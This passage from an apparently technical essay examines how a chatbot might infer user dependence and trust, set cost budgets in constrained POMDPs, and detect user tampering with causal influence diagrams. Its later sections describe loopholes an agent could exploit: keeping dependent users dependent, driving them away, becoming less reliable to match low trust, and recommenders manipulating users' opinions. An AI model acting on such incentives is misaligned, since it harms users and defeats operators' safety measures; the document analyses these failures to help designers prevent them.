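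Classifying messages more accurately would not settle whether a user is dependent. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label about 47,000 turns of conversation between people and chatbots. The categories for users' messages included distress with an external cause, internal distress and requests for help. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.70 with one human annotator and 0.59 with the other. The two humans scored 0.66 with each other, so the model was about as consistent as a person. But to identify users at psychological risk, they relied on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and loneliness. A label for external distress could help an agent recognise that a user is having a hard month, but it would not rule out dependence, because dependent users have hard months too.

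*From Reliance to Overreliance* takes a more promising approach by looking for patterns across a user's whole chat history. It looks for use that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, and rejects a threshold based on intensity because that would require deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much. Exclusive use might distinguish the two users if the person having a hard month also talks to friends and mentions doing so. The paper validates its categories against human judgement, which shows that people who study the transcripts agree about the pattern, but not how the user would cope alone.

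### Evidence that would tell them apart

To tell whether a user is dependent or going through a hard month, the agent needs an observation that is more likely in one state than in the other. Three kinds of observation are available, and each requires something from the user.

The most direct evidence is how the user behaves when the agent is away. Suppose the chatbot goes offline for a week in which a small decision comes up, and that dependent users settle it alone in 20% of cases, users in a hard month in 70%, and everyone else in 90%. If the user returns without having decided, the probability of dependence rises from 0.45 to 0.79. If they have decided, it falls to 0.17. These figures again ignore any change of state during that week. One such week distinguishes dependence from a hard month better than any number of requests for reassurance. But the user loses the help for a week, possibly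 in the middle of a family crisis, and dependent users lose the most. Accidental outages would provide the same evidence without a deliberate withdrawal, although the agent learns the result only if the user comes back and mentions it.

Kirk and colleagues used a much milder test. At the end of their month-long trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took a little time, and 44% did so. These participants had reported much more sadness when conversations ended, an average of 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for the others. Some may have said goodbye only out of politeness, since many people say please and thank you to chatbots. The researchers therefore ran the same test on people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month of regular conversations, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people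 to the two groups.

A goodbye is an ambiguous sign of dependence. Moderately warm versions of the AI produced the most goodbyes, but the coldest versions also produced many, and 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards. Choosing to say goodbye measures attachment at best, since someone can be sad to lose a chatbot and still manage their lease well without it.

An agent could also use questionnaires to ask users directly whether they feel able to decide things without it, or whether this has been an unusually difficult month. One item on an existing scale asks whether people feel "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when they cannot use AI chatbots. Such questions take time and are intrusive, and people may not know the answer if they have never had to go without the chatbot. Participants in a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had to use ChatGPT and fill in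 a short questionnaire every day for four weeks, with longer ones at intervals. Phang and colleagues report that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, even though they were offered $100 to do so. People drop out of studies for many reasons, but an unpaid user of an advice chatbot would probably tolerate far fewer questions.

The third option is to vary the help at random. Each week, a coin flip decides whether the chatbot gives a verdict or asks the user to try first. Users' hard times then fall about equally often in both kinds of week, so if users do worse after verdicts, the verdicts are the likely cause. With many users, this would let the designer estimate the transition probabilities, which are otherwise guesses. The method is less powerful for a single user, because half a year provides only about twenty-five coin flips. But each "try first" week also shows whether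 the user can decide alone.

The drawback is that some users get less help than they asked for, on days they did not choose. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be told about any experiment involving their emotional well-being and should opt in to it. The people who opt in may differ from those who do not, which would make the estimate less representative, but consent seems worth that loss. All three methods also assume that the agent is not shaping the answers it collects.

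### How well an assistant can infer trust

Trust is easier to study than dependence because researchers can ask people about it repeatedly in a short session. Srinivasan and Thomason tested what an assistant gains from access to the user's trust level and whether it can infer that level without asking. Doctors made diagnoses, and people with at least an undergraduate degree answered science questions. In both groups, each participant made 30 decisions and rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every one.

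In the first set of experiments, the assistant adapted to the trust rating. When trust was below 5, it added an explanation supporting its recommendation. This made people reject correct advice 13% to 31% less often at those moments, depending on the task, and made their final decisions 10% to 19% more accurate. When trust was above 8, the assistant instead gave reasons why its recommendation might be wrong. At those moments, people accepted incorrect advice 10% to 23% less often, and their accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. Making people wait ten seconds before accepting advice when their trust was high also helped, but telling them that the AI was "thinking" when their trust was low did not.

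The timing of explanations mattered as well as their content. Other participants saw the supporting explanation with every recommendation, whatever their level of trust, and the benefits were smaller or absent. Showing the doctors an explanation every time made their final decisions less accurate than showing them none. An estimate of trust is therefore useful to an assistant, since the same explanation can help or harm depending on when the user sees it.

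The results also held when a real language model replaced the simulated assistant. At moments of very low or very high trust, people answered 68% of questions correctly with an assistant that adapted, compared with 58% with one that did not. With the adaptive assistant, they rejected 44% of its correct answers at low trust, rather than 65%, and accepted 42% of its wrong answers at high trust, rather than 56%. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because each group had 20 to 30 people, but the effects went in the same direction in every setting.

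All of these gains depended on participants reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction alone. They compared five methods, using 45 sessions to fit them and 30 others to test them. One method, for example, keeps a running average of the AI's successes and failures:

τₜ = r(2aₜ − 1) + (1 − r) τₜ₋₁

Here τ is estimated trust on a scale from −1 to 1, a is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly old results lose their influence. The table shows how closely each estimate followed the trust people reported, and how well it detected moments of high and low trust.

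| Method | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running average of the AI's results | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same, weighted by the AI's stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Linear regression fitted to earlier sessions | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

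F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.5 means half the alarms are false and the detector misses half the real cases. An assistant relying on the best of these methods would often argue against its own correct advice when the user was already doubtful, or add a persuasive explanation when the user was already too trusting.

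The regression correlated most strongly with reported trust but was among the worst at detecting high trust, where overreliance occurs. Comparing the AI's accuracy with the user's gave the weakest correlation but tied for best at detecting low trust. Designers should therefore test an estimator on the decision it will support, because one that correlates well overall may still fail to detect very high or very low trust.

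The estimators might improve with better data. The first four methods leave out whether the user accepted the AI's advice, which is closely related to trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason grouped interactions by reported trust, the average rate of switching to the AI's answer correlated with the trust level at between 0.80 and 0.95. But those are averages over many people. A single decision to accept advice is a much weaker sign of that person's trust, because it also depends on how sure they were of their own answer.

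In this experiment, the AI and the user learned the correct answer after every question, which helped all five methods. The weekly chatbot rarely gets such feedback, so it could not calculate even the running average. Asking users to rate their trust now and then seems better, and reporting trust did not appear to change how people in the experiment relied on the AI.

### Predicting how a conversation changes someone's views

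A language model might extract more information from a conversation than a running average can. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people and a dataset called PUPPET. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. In most conditions, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging emotional reliance on AI, or beneficial, such as encouraging independence.

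Four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion produced nine scores. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's views had moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. The correlations for manipulative tactics, deception and unfairness were close to zero. A filter that detects manipulative language well may therefore still miss the conversations that change people's views most.

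Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, the statement and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far better than chance, but the models reduced error only slightly. The best model had a root-mean-square error of 20 points. Predicting the average change of 3.3 points for everyone would give an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes.

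The models were also given each person's initial level of agreement, which an agent would often lack. Some of the correlation may come from that alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. Prediction was least accurate when the chatbot had a beneficial aim and personalised its approach, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34.

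The direction of the errors matters if an operator intends to penalize the agent for the change it causes. The models erred in both directions, although the paper's abstract says they underestimate how far people's views move. GPT-4o's prediction of an average change of 2.0 points was too low, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's 5.5 and Llama 3.1's 6.1 were too high. DeepSeek V3.1 was almost exactly right at 3.2, but its prediction fell to 2.1 when the researchers gave it the personal information. Two operators using different models could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same agent was having a large effect. Any design that relies on a learned model of how people's preferences change would have to correct for such errors. Newer models may well predict better, since all four are well behind the best systems of late 2026, but an operator would still need people's own ratings to measure the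 bias.

### What usage reveals about dependence

The largest early experiment on dependence was the OpenAI and MIT trial. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109. One of the four outcomes was emotional dependence, which they measured with a questionnaire about cravings, loss of autonomy and negative feelings.

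Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effects of the randomly assigned voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. An earlier analysis, summarised by Phang and colleagues, had linked the voice versions to lower emotional dependence among people with the same amount of use. Comparing people this way loses much of the benefit of random assignment. The type of voice may affect how long people talk, so participants with equal use in different groups may differ in other ways.

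How much people chose to use the chatbot was a better guide. Those who used it more had worse outcomes whatever group they were in, and the top tenth of users showed a significant increase in emotional dependence. Because participants chose how far to exceed the daily five minutes, this is a correlation and doesn't establish cause. Heavy use may have made people more dependent, people who were becoming dependent may have used it more, or a hard month may have caused both.

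Participants who socialised less with other people at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22). Chatbot use and socialising may therefore have affected each other. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people, so an agent that estimated a user's social isolation from hours of use alone would be wrong about most individuals.

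Loneliness was much easier to infer from the content of the messages than dependence. Participants who were lonelier at the start had more conversations containing emotional cues, but Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for those with higher initial scores for emotional dependence. Their classifiers may have been detecting a need for company, which is easier to express in a message than an inability to decide alone. On the ChatGPT platform itself, people who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed more of these cues, so the messages matched how users described the relationship better than how dependent they were.

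Three features of the trial limit what it can show about dependence:

- Everyone used ChatGPT. On average, participants became less lonely and also socialised less over the four weeks, but without a group that used no AI, the researchers could not attribute either change to the chatbot.
- The first measurement of emotional dependence came at the end of the first week, so the trial missed any change before then.
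- People with high scores at the start tended to have lower scores later. Some of this is regression to the mean: an unusually high score is partly bad luck or a bad week, and the next one is likely to be closer to average. An agent could easily mistake this for recovery.

The later trial by Kirk and colleagues did find effects of random assignment. Compared with cold versions of the AI, relationship-seeking versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and a measure of reliance by about 3 points. That measure covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. The topic had a larger effect on reliance. Participants assigned to emotional conversations scored 7 points higher than those assigned to politics after the first week, and 10 points higher after the fourth. This trial had twice as many participants as the OpenAI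 and MIT one and changed the AI's behaviour more precisely, which may explain the different results.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to classify individuals by comparing how each person's sadness at parting and enjoyment of the conversations changed over the month. For 23% of participants, sadness grew while enjoyment declined, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of developing dependence. This comparison is more informative than usage alone, because someone who uses a chatbot more and also enjoys it more may just find it useful. However, it requires regular ratings from the user, and a hard month could produce the same pattern by making someone sadder and less easily pleased.

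Random assignment deals with that problem at the group level, since hard months should be equally common in every group. For every 23 people assigned to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one additional person developed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, the figure was one in 11. We can't tell from the trial which of the 11 would have been fine with a colder chatbot that talked about politics. An operator could still use the result to choose a default style for all users without estimating any one user's state.

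## Setting a cost and a budget for a harm that cannot be observed

An operator can use a trial like that one to choose a default style for everyone, but an agent that decides each week how to answer one user needs a number for the harm its answer may do.

The designer starts by giving each hidden state a cost c(s), such as 1 for a week in which the user is dependent and 0 for any other week. Nobody can observe the state, so the operator charges the agent the average cost under its belief:

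expected cost = Σₛ b(s) c(s)

In the earlier example, one request for reassurance raised the probability of dependence to 0.53, so the charge for that week is 0.53. The same formula works with more states. If severe dependence costs 4 and mild dependence costs 1, probabilities of 0.1 for severe and 0.3 for mild give a charge of 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7.

Before that week's message arrived, the predicted probability of dependence was 0.27. Users ask for reassurance in about 31% of such weeks, which raises the charge to 0.53, and in the other 69% it falls to 0.16. The average is still 0.27, so an agent that computes its belief correctly can't lower its average charge merely by collecting more or less evidence. It could do so if the charge jumped when the belief passed a threshold.

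### A limit and a price

The designer could subtract the expected cost from the reward, but would first have to decide how many solved problems are worth a week of dependence. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, note that designers often end up adjusting such weights by hand until an expert likes the resulting policy. It may be easier to set a cost budget, which is an upper limit on total expected harm. A POMDP with such a limit is a constrained POMDP, and its solution is the policy that maximises

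E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ĉ

where C is the cost and ĉ the budget. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, gave an early method for solving such problems. One of their motivating cases resembles this one. Bridges and aircraft frames weaken from fatigue that inspections reveal only imperfectly, and the owner wants to spend as little as possible on upkeep while keeping the probability of failure below a limit.

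The usual way to enforce the budget is to turn it back into a price. The agent maximises

E[reward] − λ (E[cost] − ĉ)

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that the right price can come out of the same calculation as the policy, so the designer only has to choose the budget. A learning agent can find the price by trial and error. In the algorithm of Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, λ rises after each training round in which the estimated cost exceeds the budget and falls after each round in which it doesn't.

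Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained a chatbot to handle complaints about food deliveries, using an adjustable penalty for giving vouchers. The aim was to satisfy simulated customers while giving vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. With no penalty, the chatbot gave them in 38.8%. A fixed penalty cut this to 24.6% but produced the lowest satisfaction, 2.52 out of 5. With the adjustable penalty, the rate was 30.8%, just over the limit, and satisfaction was 2.74. A simpler rule for adjusting the penalty left the rate at 34.5%.

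Vouchers are easy to count, but the theory is much weaker when the agent has to infer the cost. Zaccaria and colleagues give the first guarantee that limits both lost reward and spending over the budget after a finite number of training rounds, for an agent that learns a constrained POMDP from experience. The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies tried in training, so the final policy may still exceed the budget. It also assumes that the influence of old evidence fades at a steady rate, because their agent remembers only a window of recent observations and actions.

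That assumption is hard to meet for slow harms. Suppose differences between beliefs shrink by 15% a week, as in the prediction step of the verdict example, and γ = 0.99. The bound on the error from forgetting then falls below 1% of the largest possible cost only if the agent remembers about 61 weeks. Even with only two kinds of message and two actions, the policy would need a table with about 10³⁷ rows. Zaccaria and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid of 49 squares.

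### Ten weeks with a budget

Suppose the weekly chatbot has many users, 20% of whom are dependent at the start, and can follow either of two policies. Under policy A it always reassures. Each week this earns a reward of 1.0 per user, 10% of non-dependent users become dependent, and 5% of dependent users recover. Under policy B it coaches, by asking users to try first and then commenting on what they decide. This earns only 0.7 a week, but 2% become dependent and 20% recover. If p is the share of users who are dependent, the share a week later is

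A: p′ = 0.10 (1 − p) + 0.95 p

B: p′ = 0.02 (1 − p) + 0.80 p

After one week, p is 0.27 under A and 0.176 under B. Adding up the ten weekly values gives the expected number of dependent weeks per user, which is 4.54 under A and 1.26 under B.

Now suppose the operator sets a budget of 2.5 dependent weeks per user, without discounting. A breaks the budget and B leaves half of it unspent. If each user has to stay on one policy for all ten weeks, the best mix spends the budget exactly:

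4.54 q + 1.26 (1 − q) = 2.5

This gives q ≈ 0.38, so about 38% of users get A. The matching penalty is 0.91 per dependent week, because A earns 3.0 more than B and causes 3.28 more dependent weeks. The chatbot should reassure everyone if the penalty is lower and coach everyone if it is higher. The two policies are equally good only at 0.91, where the budget determines the split. Kim and colleagues use another small example to show that the best policy under an average budget may have to randomise in this way.

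The average is within budget, but the harm falls mostly on users assigned to policy A, who are 38% of users and have 69% of the dependent weeks. Nothing about these users justifies the difference, because the chatbot assigned them at random.

The chatbot can do better on paper by switching policies partway through:

| Scheme | Reward per user | Expected dependent weeks | Dependent after week 10 |
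|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 10.0 | 4.54 | 57% |
| B for everyone | 7.0 | 1.26 | 10% |
| A for 38%, B for 62% | 8.1 | 2.50 | 28% |
| B for five weeks, then A | 8.5 | 2.35 | 43% |
| A for five weeks, then B | 8.5 | 3.25 | 20% |

Coaching first and reassuring later earns more reward than the lottery, stays within budget and treats all users the same way. But it leaves 43% of users dependent, because most of the harm from the last five weeks of reassurance occurs after the period in which harm is counted. Reassuring first and coaching later earns the same reward and leaves less than half as many users dependent, but it exceeds the budget.

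One remedy is to add a final penalty for users who are still dependent at the end. If they keep recovering at 5% a week, each will be dependent for another 19 weeks on average. Adding those weeks brings the total to 10.4 for coaching first and 7.0 for reassuring first, which puts the two schemes in the right order. Another remedy is to count harm indefinitely with discounting, one of the two versions that Isom and colleagues set out, although a low γ would again give late harm almost no weight.

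In the other version, counting stops when the process reaches a final state, which for a chatbot would most obviously be the user cancelling. A dependent user who cancels then stops adding to the total, even if they can't cope without the chatbot. An agent with little budget left could therefore gain by driving dependent users away.

The budget also limits only the estimated harm. If the estimator misses half of all dependent weeks, policy A appears to cause 2.27 of them instead of 4.54. The chatbot could then reassure everyone every week and stay within a budget of 2.5.

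### What to charge for

The example penalises the agent for the level of dependence, so every week in which a user is dependent counts against it. This rewards the agent for preventing dependence and for helping people recover, but it also penalises the agent for dependence it did not cause. Of the 1.26 dependent weeks under coaching, 0.77 come from users who were already dependent when they arrived, and an operator who wanted a good record could turn such people away. A penalty on the level also gives the agent a reason to change the user's state, which conflicts with designs that try to remove any such incentive.

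Charging for the increase in dependence seems fairer, but it has worse loopholes. If recoveries count as negative increases, the weekly changes cancel out and leave only the difference between the end and the start:

Σₜ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) = p₁₀ − p₀

Policy A then has a cost of 0.37 and policy B has a cost of −0.10. The cost is zero for a user who becomes dependent in the first week and recovers in the tenth.

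If the operator assigns a cost only to new cases of dependence and gives no credit for recovery, A's cost is 0.58 per user and B's is 0.17. If A then changes so that dependent users never recover, its cost falls to 0.52, because people who stay dependent can't become dependent again. This way of setting the cost therefore rewards the agent for keeping dependent users dependent.

Poupart and colleagues suggest adding a cost of 1 when the process first reaches an undesirable state, and nothing after that. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever reaching that state, which is easy to explain to a regulator or a user. For someone who starts out independent, the probability of becoming dependent within ten weeks is 65% under A and 18% under B. However, once a user is dependent, the agent incurs no further cost, whatever it does.

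For trust, the natural penalty is the gap between the user's trust τ and the agent's reliability r, once the designer has put both on the same scale. The agent should compute this gap for each state and then average over its belief b, which gives Σₛ b(s) |τ(s) − r|. Averaging the trust first can hide the error. Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time and thinks the user's trust is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average trust is 0.7, which gives a gap of zero, but the user's actual trust is either 0.2 too low or 0.2 too high.

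An agent can close the gap between a user's trust and its own reliability by changing either one. If the user trusts it too much, it can become more reliable or admit its limits. If the user trusts it too little, it can earn more trust, but it can also become less reliable. For example, an agent that is right 90% of the time could close the gap with a user whose trust is 0.6 by being right only 60% of the time. The reward for good answers may outweigh the incentive to do this, but the designer can remove the incentive by fixing r at a reliability measured in advance.

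The level seems the best of these choices for dependence, as long as the operator allows for users who arrive already dependent and adds a final charge.

### A limit for each user

Poupart and colleagues warn that a limit on expected cost still allows the actual cost in any one case to exceed that limit. They advise against forbidding this outright, because in an uncertain world almost every policy has some chance of a bad outcome, and the few that don't would be too cautious to be useful.

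Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose something in between. In their example, a rover can take either of two tunnels. Tunnel A promises more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cause damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certain to be clear. The budget for expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks in A, the expected cost of entering rises to 8. The best policy under an ordinary budget still sends the rover in, because the expected cost is only 2 when the sensor reports no rocks, which brings the average to 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

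After a user asks for reassurance three times in three weeks, a chatbot might estimate a 0.91 probability that the user is dependent and still keep reassuring them, because other users with uneventful logs lower the average across users.

Their recursive constraint applies the budget again after every observation. At each point, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must be within the limit:

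W(hₜ) + γᵗ V(bₜ) ≤ ĉ

Here W is the expected cost already incurred given the history hₜ, and V is the expected future cost given the current belief. In six test problems, a standard solver exceeded the budget in 36% to 75% of runs, while the solver that Ho and colleagues wrote for the recursive constraint never did. The loss in reward varied widely. In a problem where a rover collects rock samples, reward fell from 11.98 to 11.77, and in a larger version it fell from 10.78 to 6.61.

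In the ten-week example, the recursive constraint rules out the lottery because a user's expected total rises to 4.54 as soon as the chatbot assigns them to policy A. The constraint still allows coaching first and reassuring later, since the expected total stays at 2.35 throughout if the messages reveal nothing. A designer who adopts recursive limits therefore still needs a final charge.

A limit for individual users can be impossible to meet for people who arrive dependent. Even with coaching from the first week, such a user can expect 3.86 dependent weeks, compared with 0.61 for someone who arrives independent. Neither policy can keep the user who arrives dependent within the limit of 2.5 weeks. Isom and colleagues require their constraint to hold for every starting state, so it could not be met in this example.

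Another approach is to count only the harm beyond what a sensible alternative would have caused. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define individual harm as a strictly worse outcome than a baseline action would have produced, and look for policies that maximise reward while controlling the rate of such harm. With coaching as the baseline, policy A adds 4.3 dependent weeks for a user who starts out dependent and 3.0 for one who doesn't, so one limit on added harm could apply to both. But the operator can never observe how the same user would have fared under the other policy, and has to estimate the difference from data on other users.

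Researchers who train language models have met the same problem with prompts instead of users. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score how harmful it is, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that very safe replies can offset unsafe ones in that average. If any score above 0 is unsafe, a reply scoring −10 and another scoring 5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0. Peng, Guo and colleagues started from a model whose average was already acceptable although nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and found that further training with the average limit did not make it safer. Their alternative replaces every negative score with 0 before averaging, so that safe replies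 cannot offset unsafe ones. An operator could treat users in the same way, by adding up only the amounts by which individuals exceed their limits.

Later work has tightened the constraint in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires a high probability that the limit holds. This guards against sampling error, but the limit still applies to an average, so it can be met even when harm is concentrated in a few users. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which would better suit a designer worried about the worst-affected users.

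Any limit set for an individual user depends on the chatbot's belief about that user. Someone who keeps asking for reassurance while their parent is in hospital looks much like a dependent user, so the chatbot would count those weeks against their budget. It might then stop reassuring them while their parent was still in hospital. A limit on the average across users would be less likely to cause this, because the chatbot could offset that person's apparent cost against other people's.

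### A chatbot that scores its replies for dependency

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built a supportive chatbot that puts an explicit price on dependency. It starts from a description of the user, including their goals, boundaries and vulnerability, and computes a "care signal" m between 0 and 1. A small language model then writes five candidate replies. For one of them, a higher m makes the wording more predictable. Four further models score each reply from 1 to 5, and the system combines the scores into a utility:

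U = 1.00 × autonomy support − 1.00 × dependency risk − 1.25 × coercion risk + 0.35 × supportiveness

The chatbot is meant to rule out replies whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold κ(m), which depends on the care signal, and send the remaining reply with the highest utility. Manir and Oates give no value or formula for κ, and their procedure for choosing a reply uses only utility.

On 200 test conversations, average utility was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement has little to do with dependency:

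| Score | Fine-tuned model | Full system | Effect on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 3.791 | 3.811 | +0.020 |
| Dependency risk | 2.327 | 2.301 | +0.026 |
| Coercion risk | 2.053 | 1.891 | +0.203 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |

About four fifths of the gain comes from less coercive replies and only a tenth from lower dependency risk. Manir and Oates trained a third version on pairs of better and worse replies. Its dependency risk was 2.299, slightly lower than the full system's.

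Even the overall gain is uncertain, because the same four models choose the reply and grade the result. If the five candidates were equally good and the models' errors were random and normally distributed, the highest score would still be about 1.16 standard deviations above average. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.22 could therefore produce the whole improvement of 0.25.

One comparison is also hard to explain. Without the candidate shaped by the care signal, average utility was 0.025, lower than with no selection. Adding that candidate raised the average to 0.41, although the system chose it in only 34 of the 200 conversations. If nothing else changed, choosing it must have raised utility by an average of about 2.3 points in those conversations, or nine times the headline gain.

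Human judgement could settle whether the replies are better, but the only human evaluation had one annotator and 24 examples. The annotator preferred the full system's reply in 14 of them, and random choice would produce 14 or more such preferences 27% of the time. The conversations were synthetic, written from templates. Manir and Oates also tested the fine-tuned model on ten real emotional-support conversations, but they have no results for the full system on real users.

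The system also avoids having to infer a hidden state. The example input that Manir and Oates print includes the line "Vulnerability: 0.72", and they trained the part that produces the care signal to predict vulnerability from descriptions of this kind. A deployed chatbot would have to infer that number from the conversation. The system also has no budget over time. It scores each reply separately and keeps no running total of expected harm, so the utility does not penalise the twenty-fifth verdict in a row about the lease more than the first.

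## Checking whether the agent gains by changing the user

An agent penalised for user dependence can still gain by causing it if a dependent user brings in more reward than the penalty removes. Making users dependent for that gain would be user tampering, which means changing the user's hidden state because the change brings the agent more reward later.

A designer can test for user tampering by training the agent twice. In the first run, simulated users respond to the agent as the designer's model predicts. The second run is identical, except that the agent's actions cannot affect the users' trust or dependence. If the agent learns to act differently in the two runs, some of its choices in the first run depended on their effect on the user.

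The test comes from research on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or articles people see. It requires training an agent twice, which is laborious, but a simple diagram can sometimes show beforehand that the agent has no incentive to change the user.

### Drawing what affects what

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to read an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram, which shows a decision problem as variables joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its reward and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that one variable can affect another, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

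One of their examples is a recommender that earns reward when a user clicks on the posts it shows. Two routes lead from its decision to its reward:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the recommender to get reward by finding posts that suit the user. But it also has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions, because it can affect them and doing so changes its expected reward. For example, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, the recommender could get more reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

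Formally, the agent has a control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent knows when it decides. U is the total reward under the optimal policy. U(X_d) is the total reward if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else stayed as the optimal policy left it. The definition therefore asks whether changing X alone would change the reward.

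Checking this directly requires numbers, but Everitt and colleagues proved a rule that needs only the diagram. A control incentive over X is possible only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through X to the reward. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no such path leads from the decision to them, so the recommender cannot have a control incentive over them.

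A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effect along it may be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a diagram can therefore rule out a goal of this kind but never establish one. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, since it starts from a causal graph that someone has already drawn. A designer who leaves out the arrow from verdicts to dependence will wrongly conclude that the chatbot has nothing to gain.

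The rule covers a single decision, but the weekly chatbot makes one every week. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) handles this by examining one decision at a time and holding the agent's later policy fixed. If part of the user's state is hidden, the designer has to look for paths through the hidden part as well as the observed part.

Three possible rewards for the chatbot give different results:

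| What earns reward | Path through the user's dependence |
|---|---|
| The user's rating of this reply, and nothing later | None, if dependence changes only after the rating |
| The user coming back next week | Reply → dependence → return visit → reward |
| Solved problems, less a charge for estimated dependence | Reply → dependence → later messages → belief → charge |

The second reward does not include dependence, but the path still exists. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that leaving the user's state out of the reward is not enough, because that state interacts with things the reward includes. In the third case, the operator creates the path deliberately, by adding a penalty to discourage the chatbot from causing dependence. The penalty also creates a path from reply to messages to belief that bypasses dependence, which makes reward-input tampering possible.

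Most chatbots that hold long conversations have some path of this kind. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants try to satisfy the preferences they currently infer and do not account for changes in the user. Such an assistant would treat a request for another verdict as evidence of the user's preferences, even if its earlier verdicts had led the user to ask.

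### Alice, Bob and the hidden variable

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first version 2021) applies these diagrams to recommenders that learn by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. Such a recommender usually keeps a record of what it has shown and what the user has clicked, and its designers treat that record as the full state of an MDP.

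Kasirzadeh and Evans use the example of two students, Alice and Bob, to show what this leaves out. Both have just joined a media platform, where the recommender shows them the same three articles about student politics, and both click on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of them, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click if it next offers an article on federal politics.

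The record therefore cannot explain what happens next without a further variable for the user's interests, which the recommender never observes. Kasirzadeh and Evans add this variable to the diagram with two kinds of arrow. One runs from the user's interests to their later clicks. The other runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests, since what people read may change what they care about. They do not specify how strong this second effect is or which way it goes. Together, the arrows form a path:

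recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → later reward

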